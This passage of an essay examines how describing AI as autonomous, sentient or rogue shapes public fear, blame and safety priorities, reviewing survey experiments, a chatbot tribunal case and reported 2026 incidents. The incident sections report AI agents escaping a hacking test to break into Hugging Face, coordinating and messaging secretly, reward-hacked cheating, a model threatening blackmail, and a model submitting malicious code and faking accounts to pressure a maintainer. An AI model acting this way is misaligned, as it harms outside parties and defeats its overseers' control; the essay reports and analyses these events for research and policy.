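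If this is right, fear of extinction draws little of the public's energy away from other concerns, which makes distraction less likely. The message can still convince some people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a 2026 study of the audience at a Harvard University event that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 percent to 70 percent, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. However, the audience had chosen to spend time on the subject and started out far from sceptical, and agreeing with a statement after a talk takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

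## Experiments on describing AI as autonomous, sentient or human-like

Experimenters can test whether a description of AI changes opinions by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same system. If the groups then differ in how dangerous they think it is, the description is probably the reason. Some researchers change what the system is said to be able to do. Others keep the facts the same and change only the verbs, or keep the description the same and give the system a face, a name or a friendly manner.

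### Corion, a fictional assistant

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults to separate autonomy from sentience, which stories about AI often combine. They first ran pilot studies with 374 other people, partly to learn how people understood the two words. Participants associated autonomy with independence, decision-making and control. They associated sentience with pleasure, pain and moods, but also with self-awareness, free will and even life, so the popular idea of sentience already included some autonomy.

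Participants in the main experiments read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. Seven statements and a short example described Corion as having or lacking a property. In the autonomy example, a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature. The autonomous Corion turns itself on and changes its goal from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat, while the non-autonomous Corion stays off until somebody turns it on for a new calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the same breeze and stays content for a long time afterwards, while the non-sentient one feels nothing.

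All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. So even the version with neither property had a boss and colleagues, unlike a calculator. Participants rated Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience. They also answered questions about robots and AIs in general, such as whether these might harm future generations and whether the participants supported three bans on advanced AI, including one on developing sentient AI.

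The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy. Readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 for the other version. They also rated its sentience about 30 points higher, although the text hadn't mentioned feelings. Their ratings of the harm AI might do were about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. This was a small effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers) of 0.28. A randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would give a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58 percent of the time. Support for bans did not reliably change.

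In the second experiment, 256 people read either that Corion was sentient or that it wasn't. Describing it as sentient raised both perceived harm and support for bans by about as much as describing it as autonomous had raised perceived harm.

The last two experiments combined the texts, so each participant read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 also dropped the labels naming the two properties, in case they clashed with participants' own definitions. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test results.

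| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | no reliable change | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | no reliable change | no reliable change | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | no reliable change | no reliable change | no reliable change |

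Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in every experiment, though the effect was smallest in the largest one. Describing it as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in a third. Pauketat and colleagues call the effects of sentience on perceived threat and policy support "inconsistent".

The researchers suggest a good explanation for the change in perceived harm. In Experiment 2, readers of the sentient version rated Corion's autonomy about 37 points higher, although the text described only senses and feelings, and they may have feared the autonomy they inferred. In the later experiments, the text stated whether Corion was autonomous, and feelings on their own no longer made AI seem more harmful. Exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 also support this explanation, but it accounts less well for the lower support for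 bans in Experiment 3. ChatGPT appeared between the second and third experiments and may have changed what people thought of when they read about a sentient assistant. Chance is also a reasonable explanation for two small effects in opposite directions.

Pauketat and colleagues also pooled the four experiments in a meta-analysis. Across all measures, sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy, 0.90 against 0.70. The average includes ratings of Corion's mind, which sentience raised greatly, and of how well people should treat AIs, which both properties raised, so it doesn't show that sentience is more frightening. Autonomy had the more reliable effect on perceived harm. That fits the polls, in which many more people worried about AI acting on its own than believed it was sentient.

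People who had become more afraid of AI were no keener to ban it, even though perceived harm and support for bans were strongly correlated in all four experiments. However, the rise in fear was small, and only part of it would probably carry over into support for a ban. With a correlation of about 0.5, an effect of 0.28 on fear might produce one of about 0.14 on support for bans, which is too small to detect reliably among 254 people. The corresponding figure for Experiment 4 is even smaller. The experiments therefore give no evidence of a large effect on support for bans, but there may be a small one. The bans were also drastic, and people might respond differently to a question about safety tests or an off switch.

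Some of the extra fear may have been sensible. The autonomous Corion changed its goal from doing calculations to something that interested it more. An office manager would have reason to worry about such an assistant, whether or not it seemed alive.

### The same facts in different words

Critics of anthropomorphic language usually worry about otherwise accurate articles that say a program "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this complaint in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans without a background in computer science seven or eight pages of real articles, in one of two versions with the same content.

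The researchers added or removed verbs that suggest human activity and sentences in which the AI does the acting. For example, one version might include "AI is crafting content", while the other would describe people using AI to produce content. One article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Some participants read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. A fifth group read an openly alarming packet about the dangers of AI, which the researchers did not edit. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, they had 815 participants.

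Participants answered five groups of questions before and after reading:

- who was responsible when the use of AI caused harm
- whether people might lose control of AI
- whether AI would replace human workers
- how much safety testing could achieve
- whether AI was good or bad for society

Hou and colleagues analyzed their results using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis (for example, that wording changes nothing) than under another (that it has an effect of roughly the size the researchers thought plausible). They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and too close to 1 as inconclusive.

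When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures. The evidence was inconclusive on the thirteenth, about whether AI would match human teachers. For loss of control, the results were about seven times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one.

The blame results were similar. Participants read short accounts of harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility. On average they put the user first and the AI last. Describing AI in human terms didn't noticeably change this order, and the evidence favoured no effect for all three parties by factors between 6 and 7.5. The question isn't settled, because an experiment on AI-made art by Epstein and colleagues found that wording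 did shift responsibility. The cases used by Hou and colleagues mostly involved people relying on a faulty answer or misusing the system, and participants never had to judge an agent that had acted on its own.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of wording but not against a modest one, so the evidence against any effect is weaker than the count of 12 out of 13 suggests. For outcomes on a five-point scale, the researchers expected a meaningful effect to be about half a point. That is large compared with most effects in this field, and a smaller one could easily go unnoticed. When they analysed the two technologies separately, 17 of 26 results favoured no effect. When they halved the expected effect in this analysis, only five did, and most of the rest became inconclusive. For language models, the technology people have in mind when they worry about rogue AI, the result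 on loss of control was inconclusive even before that change.

The alarming packet had a different effect. It contained a white paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and a report of tests in which an AI model threatened blackmail. The table shows the average changes, in points on a five-point scale.

| View | Language models, human-like wording | Language models, plain wording | Recommendation systems, human-like wording | Recommendation systems, plain wording | Alarming packet |
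|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People may lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

Readers of the alarming packet viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). Their views on the responsibility of users and developers didn't change, and the result for the AI's own responsibility was inconclusive.

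Hou and colleagues also report the alarming packet's effect on fear of losing control as inconclusive, but their test was poorly suited to detecting one. They asked different questions before and after reading, and the later ones were more extreme, such as whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably for that reason. It fell least among readers of the alarming packet, which suggests that the packet did make them more worried than they would otherwise have been. Agreement also fell about twice as much among people who had read about film and product recommendations as among those who had read about language models. That gap is larger than either difference between human-like and plain wording. The researchers didn't test these comparisons, so they are only suggestive, but an article's topic seems to have mattered more than whether its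 wording was human-like.

Participants also described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. Those who had read the alarming packet described the chatbot in more human-like terms. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is below even their threshold for moderate evidence. If the effect is real, fear may lead people to describe AI as alive, as well as the reverse.

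Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found similar results in an earlier experiment on trust, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They asked 954 people to choose between paired imaginary products, such as two drones or two health apps. In each pair, one product, picked at random, was described in human-like language and the other in plain language. The human-like descriptions presented the program as a thinker, an independent agent or a partner in conversation, or used biological terms such as "neurons". When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people chose the one described in human-like language 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

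The product mattered more than the wording. People tended to prefer human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but in one of the two studies they tended to avoid such descriptions of drones. When Inie and colleagues swapped the kinds of human-like language between products in the second study, some of these preferences stayed with the product. Participants' comments suggest why the wording had so little influence. Many were choosing what they saw as the lesser of two evils, and one would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Biological terms had no reliable effect overall, which is slight evidence against the idea that calling AI alive changes how people feel about it. But "neurons", one of the terms used, is a familiar technical metaphor and much milder than calling AI a new species.

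In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. The result held up in a second study with 604 people. These results are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues, who didn't ask about mental capacities. A description may change what people think a machine is without changing how dangerous they think it is. Similarly, the texts about Corion changed readers' ratings of its mind far more than their ratings of AI's harm.

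### Human-like design

Companies describe chatbots as human-like and also build them to talk like people. Researchers studying this kind of design often ask whether it leads users to trust a system too much, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that the system will seem like a threat.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a chatty or a machine-like writing style. Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

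The researchers conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust, but their results are more mixed. People who found the adviser more human-like also thought it more competent, and those who thought it more competent saw less risk in its advice. Yet before the researchers took trust into account, human-likeness went with slightly more perceived risk. Overall, it seemed to go with less perceived risk among people who said they knew little about finance, and with more among those who were knowledgeable. Trust based on warmth didn't lower perceived risk at all.

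The chatty style made the adviser seem slightly more human, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but none of the eight combinations of face, name and style reliably changed how much people trusted it. The evidence for a calming effect therefore comes from differences between people, many of whom had seen the same chatbot. A trusting person might find it both more human and more competent, without either opinion causing the other. The risk in question was also that of losing money on one investment, which is very different from the risk of losing control of AI.

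*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants chatted with a real language model in their own language for about four minutes, mostly about everyday things such as food. In the first study, 68 percent called the chatbot somewhat or completely human-like, and 75 percent rated it as conscious to some degree. But when asked in open questions what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned how well the conversation flowed, and almost a quarter how quickly the chatbot replied. This is a reason for caution about polls on AI minds, because people will rate a machine's consciousness when asked even if the idea wouldn't have occurred to them.

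The second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied the chatbot's design. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, an informal style and uneven response times. It also showed warmth and asked friendly questions. Participants rated it about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but not more competent, intelligent or conscious.

To measure trust, the researchers gave participants 100 points that they could exchange for money. Participants could send any number of these points to the chatbot, which received three times as many and decided how many to return. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions, and the Bayes factors strongly favoured no difference. However, they sent more messages to the human-like version.

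That average combines results that differed between some countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's reported trust in the chatbot, while in Japan one of the human-like versions reduced it. These results are tentative, with only about 100 people per version in each country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present them as exploratory. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the work while at Google Research. They state that the company had no role in the study. They also note that a chat about food may not predict how people respond to a friendly machine when they need medical advice or are in a crisis.

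### Independence and friendliness

The texts that changed people's views of AI's dangers gave them new information about what AI could do. Corion could start itself and change its own goals, and the model in the alarming packet had threatened blackmail. Articles that differed only in their verbs gave both groups of readers the same information, and their opinions hardly differed. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about human extinction changed opinions, but they also contained claims about danger.

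The verb "decides" could also lead readers to think that a program chooses freely, but most may discount it, just as people say that a phone thinks it is in Paris without attributing any beliefs to the phone. Readers would find it harder to discount the statement in one of the Corion texts that a system "acts completely independently from others in the world".

This also helps to explain how human-likeness can go with both trust and fear. People can infer a good deal about what a system might do against their wishes from its independence, but little from a friendly manner. That may be why "friend" and "thief" went with opposite attitudes in the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected. Three experiments found that describing AI as independent slightly raises perceived harm. The evidence that friendliness lowers fear is weaker. It comes mostly from correlations, and trust didn't rise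 overall in the experiments that varied friendly design.

None of these experiments tested whether a description of AI changes how people divide their worry between misuse and loss of control, so they don't show whether life-like descriptions draw attention away from misuse. On the harm questions in the Corion experiments, someone afraid of rogue machines would score the same as someone afraid of governments that use them. Hou and colleagues asked about loss of control but had no matching question about misuse. An experimenter could test this by describing the same system as independent to one group and as obedient to another, then asking each group which danger deserved more money.

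The experiments were also short, and most took place online with paid volunteers. All the Corion participants came from Prolific, whose users aren't typical of Americans in their attitudes to AI. In the wording experiment, the whole task took an average of 38 minutes, and participants had already spent years hearing that computers think and learn. A few pages of plain language can't undo that, so the experiment compares slightly more human-like language with slightly less. It can't show what would have happened if journalists had never described computers in human terms. The reading test might also have led people to concentrate on the facts and pay less attention to the style.

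Corion, the drones and the health apps were all fictional, and people may not worry much about a machine they know is made up. The Corion results came out in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People who have read about the break-in now have a real example, so another description of an independent machine might alarm them more, or add little to what they already believe.

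## Who is blamed when an AI system causes harm

A description of AI could change whom people hold responsible for what it does without making them more afraid of it. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that talk of rogue agents helps companies escape blame. The most directly relevant experiment is about art, and its results support only part of this suspicion.

### Credit for a portrait

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning program, for $432,500. Its initial estimate was $10,000. Christie's had promoted the portrait as "not the product of a human mind", and many news reports also credited the program.

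*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists some of the people this left out. The program learned from paintings by Renaissance masters. Ian Goodfellow had invented the method, and three other researchers had developed the version that produced the picture. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had shared code online, which the Parisian art collective Obvious seems to have reused with light changes. Obvious chose, printed and sold the picture, and received all the money.

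Critics of anthropomorphism had suggested that treating a program as human-like might make everyone involved seem less responsible. To test this, Epstein and colleagues wrote a story modelled on the portrait, with four human roles. A "technologist" created the learning algorithm, a "crowd" made the training pictures, an "artist" trained the algorithm on them, and a "curator" selected the final picture and took it to auction. The story ended with a sale at a prestigious auction house for some participants and with a fine for breaching copyright for others.

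The first study had about 130 participants, and all of them read the same description of the program. Those who rated the program as more human-like than the median gave it more responsibility, an average of 4.75 against 3.03 for the others. The link was stronger when the story ended in a fine. But the same people also gave more responsibility to the technologist and the crowd, and no less to the artist, so some of them may have chosen high numbers for everything.

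The second study avoided that problem by randomly assigning about 320 people to one of two descriptions. One described the AI as a tool that a human artist used, and the other described it as an agent, an artist that acted independently. The table shows how the agent description changed people's answers compared with the tool description. The figures are approximate conversions of the published test results to Cohen's d, the measure used for the Corion experiments.

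| Party | Responsibility | Money (fine or award) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | +0.29 | not asked |
| Artist | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Technologist | +0.35 | +0.49 |
| Curator | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Crowd | no reliable change | no reliable change |

When the system was described as an agent, participants assigned less responsibility to the artist, who used it, and more to the technologist, who built it. They shifted responsibility in the same way whether the story ended in a sale or a fine. Perhaps they reasoned that a tool's output reflects the skill or carelessness of its user, while the output of a system that acts independently reflects how it was built.

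The changes in how participants divided money are weaker evidence than the responsibility ratings about whether people blame humans less, even though they look larger. Participants divided $400,000 among the four human roles, and the AI could neither pay nor receive anything, so every dollar they took from the artist had to go to another person. The technologist's higher responsibility rating is stronger evidence because participants could lower one rating without raising another.

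The effects were modest. Under both descriptions, participants held the artist most responsible, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

If the result applies to more serious harm, the headline "Rogue AI destroys company's records" would help the office manager in the freight company example and hurt the model's developer. The vendor's lawyer, who wanted to blame the manager, was wise to call the agent a powerful tool. Nguyen and colleagues fear the opposite effect for developers. In MIT Sloan's press release *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020), Epstein warned that anthropomorphising AI "can reduce and shift the accountability among humans". The experiment supports "shift" better than "reduce", since only the artist lost responsibility.

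One description had the AI artist acting independently and also described it in human terms. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences mattered. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the harm they studied was a copyright fine, which is very different from a deleted database or an injured pedestrian.

### Other studies of blame

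Epstein and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Gill in which people found it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, because they held the car itself responsible. However, the study compared a self-driving car with a human driver, not two descriptions of the same car.

Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports experiments based on real cases of wrongdoing involving AI. People blamed an AI more when they attributed more of a mind to it. They also gave the company a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it among the parties, but they didn't blame the company less when they rated each party separately. A larger share for one party leaves less for the others, so the company's smaller share doesn't show that participants considered it less blameworthy.

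Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording had no noticeable effect on blame, but their participants ranked the parties by blame instead of rating each one. A ranking can miss the kind of change that Epstein and colleagues found, which did not alter the order of the humans.

In most of these studies, people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a mind or acting for itself. The evidence that they blamed the company behind it less is much weaker. None of the studies covered a case in which an AI agent attacked an outsider while its developer was testing it.

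### A chatbot before a tribunal

Judges and tribunals don't have to follow the public's intuitions about blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered whether the airline could avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer.

Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt applied after flying and did not receive the reduction.

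The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

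In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and the person or company they act for is usually responsible for what they say in that role. Proving that the chatbot was an agent in this sense would therefore have done little to help Air Canada. To avoid liability, the airline needed to prove the much stronger claim that the chatbot was an independent party.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was simple to decide. The chatbot gave a wrong answer on its owner's website, and only one company was involved. The case didn't involve a system that worked toward a goal for several days in ways its owner hadn't ordered.

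### Four accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced, when agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, said the models "were told to hack" but not "to leave the building".

The main accounts agree on this outline but assign responsibility differently. OpenAI published its fullest explanation for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. METR published its findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) then explained the summer's incidents for the Associated Press (AP). The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on November 16 in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,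 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| Account | Who acted | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models, taking "dangerous actions that no human directed" | Habits learned in training, and missing safeguards | Isolation, monitoring, alignment training and faster responses to warnings |
| METR | About 700 agents working together | Impossible tasks, and an effort to learn how the test was scored | Outside the scope of the investigation |
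| California Attorney General's Office | OpenAI, through its agents | A decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight | Court orders and civil penalties |
| Veiga | AI models that "acted on their own" | Not settled, though some observers pointed to disabled guardrails | Better testing, and talks between the United States and China |

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world". The phrase frames an attack on another company as a useful warning to everyone, including companies that had no part in the test. OpenAI also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", without saying who should have prevented it.

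OpenAI is franker in the rest of the post. It traced the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and partly to its own choices. It hadn't run its monitoring system on these tests, which it estimated would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how serious this was. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

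OpenAI also reported that the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the company gave them the instructions and software controls that ChatGPT normally uses. This makes it hard to choose between blaming the model and blaming the conditions. The models must have had the tendency for these measures to reduce it, but OpenAI knew how to make it much rarer and had left the measures out.

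METR's investigators described the agents much as a detective would describe a gang, including how they divided the work, what they were trying to find out, and why some joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI's post adds that other agents declined to take part. These descriptions are more than figures of speech because they are based on the agents' written reasoning and on more than 70,000 messages and files.

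They could still give a misleading impression of the causes, because METR examined only the agents, not OpenAI's own investigation process or planned remedies. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting, it was aware that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Readers who learn a lot about what the agents did and nothing about what the managers decided may conclude that the agents were the only cause. Nguyen and colleagues described a similar danger. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would work.

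California's lawyers wrote of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had done the hacking. They called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismissed "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Bonta also compared AI with ordinary products, saying that nobody should build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

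Yet the complaint repeatedly describes the models as agents. It refers to "coordinated actions by hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents", and says that models don't behave predictably and can take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions". The lawyers need this language because testing passive models with weak safeguards would not have been dangerous. Behaviour can be both unpredictable and foreseeable, since a company may be unable to predict which system an agent will attack but still have good reason to expect that it will attack something.

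The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means roughly an unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of the community. Besides civil penalties, Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. (Barmann reports a claim for damages, but the complaint's title asks for penalties, which go to the government and don't compensate a victim.)

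These are allegations, and some of the facts are disputed. The state's lawyers write that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote in an August post that its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and that it connected the alarm with Hugging Face on July 20 and then notified the company. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The difference matters because a developer has a much weaker claim to have supervised its agents if it had to learn from the victim what they were doing.

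### What the news reports did with "rogue"

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In the same statement, it disclosed that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop models from attempting risky hacking. OpenAI didn't use the word "rogue" in that statement, but the next day The Philadelphia Inquirer ran an AP story under the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). The headline also presented OpenAI's description of what the models had done as an attempt to shift blame.

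By November journalists were using the same language in stories about the company's legal responsibility. In a single opening sentence, Boone reported that California was suing OpenAI and that OpenAI's system had hacked another company "on its own". The French news agency AFP reported an allegation that the company had endangered the public "when its agents went rogue", in a story The Straits Times published as *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Neither writer seems to have seen any contradiction between describing the system as independent and reporting on the company's responsibility. In September, Veiga had defined going rogue as taking "action beyond the task it was asked to perform". That definition attributes no rebellion or malice to the machine and leaves open whether somebody should have prevented the action.

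Other reports focused on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the technical report OpenAI published on the same day as its August post, and led with the signs the company had missed. The two kinds of story may have given readers different ideas of who was at fault, but nobody has tested that. A handful of articles also can't show how the press as a whole covered the break-in.

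Politicians also combined the two approaches. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states were seeking answers because OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model that gained unauthorised access to several networks. "Unleashed" suggests both an animal with a will of its own and an owner who let it go.

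### A severe form of dishonesty

Another test in July 2026 involved two organisations, so it is closer to the case of the artist and the technologist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October.

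Calling the model dishonest treats the cause as a moral fault inside the model. But the test had also given the model internet access, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. People who see those settings as the cause would look to better isolation for a remedy, while those who blame dishonesty would look to training.

The institute's follow-up work, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, partly supports the second approach. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. So a mistaken belief that the target was imaginary can't fully explain what happened. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also noted more often that they were being tested, so their better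 behaviour might not carry over to situations they take to be real.

If the public reasons as Epstein's participants did, calling Claude dishonest shifts responsibility from the institute, which was using the model, to Anthropic, which built it. A company trying mainly to avoid blame would have done better to talk about the test's settings. Anthropic may still gain, since it benefits from a reputation for candour about safety and the phrase doesn't commit it to paying anybody.

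### Agent language and company liability

Law and custom already treat animals as acting on their own while holding their owners responsible. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner has to pay in many places even though no one ordered the dog to bite, and the case against the owner is stronger if the dog has bitten people before. California similarly argues that the agents' independence is the hazard and that OpenAI should be held liable because it knew about that hazard. Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 known incidents.

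Describing an AI system as an agent helps a company if the description implies that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Where liability depends on carelessness, the company can argue that it took every precaution a reasonable developer would take and that the system did something unheard of. "Rogue" and "unprecedented" suit that argument better than "autonomous", because a company that sells autonomous agents has already told its customers to expect them to act without step-by-step direction.

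OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded publicly to the lawsuit by saying that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He is partly right. Veiga reports that Anthropic disclosed, days after OpenAI's own disclosure, that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and that Meta reported a similar case in August. If every laboratory has the problem, punishing one of them may change little, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued about structural risk. But a careful company would guard against a danger that the whole industry knows about. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May is much better evidence of what the company should have expected in early July, because Anthropic and Meta had not yet made their disclosures.

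Companies can also face claims when nobody thinks the AI acted for itself. The Straits Times reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The province wants to hold the company responsible for its own part in a crime that a person committed. Whether a court sees the AI as an agent or a tool, it can ask what the company knew and how it responded.

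The choice of words probably matters more when different organisations build, sell and use a system. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test, so shifting blame from user to developer would still leave OpenAI to blame. The freight company, its vendor and the developer of the model would each gain or lose from such a shift, and each has a reason to prefer a different description. The California case may not help them much, because a judge could decide it on what OpenAI told the public, or on the meaning of public nuisance, without settling who should pay when an agent that a customer bought and deployed breaks into someone else's server.

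## How AI companies and researchers divide their safety work

If seeing AI as an independent creature shifts blame towards the model and its makers, it could also shift safety work towards studying how models behave and away from stopping people who misuse them. The large AI companies don't publish budgets that separate these two kinds of work, but they do publish the dangers they plan to guard against, and researchers publish what they think needs work. Changes in those lists are the main evidence of such a shift, along with a few counts and prices.

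### Which dangers the companies plan for

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. The company names certain capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for them and promises precautions if it finds them.

Google DeepMind's plan has changed the most clearly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set seven "critical capability levels" across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In all four areas, the company described the danger as people misusing the model or getting its help with an attack. The autonomy level was a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind wrote that even this model, which would fit Tegmark's definition of a species,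 could pose large risks "if misused". The company left misaligned AI to future versions of the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) said that the first version, published nine months earlier, had "primarily focused on misuse risk". The update also covered deceptive alignment, which the company described as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. The company planned to detect when a model developed the reasoning abilities this would require, and then monitor the model automatically. By September 2025, version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* treated misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment as three separate kinds of risk.

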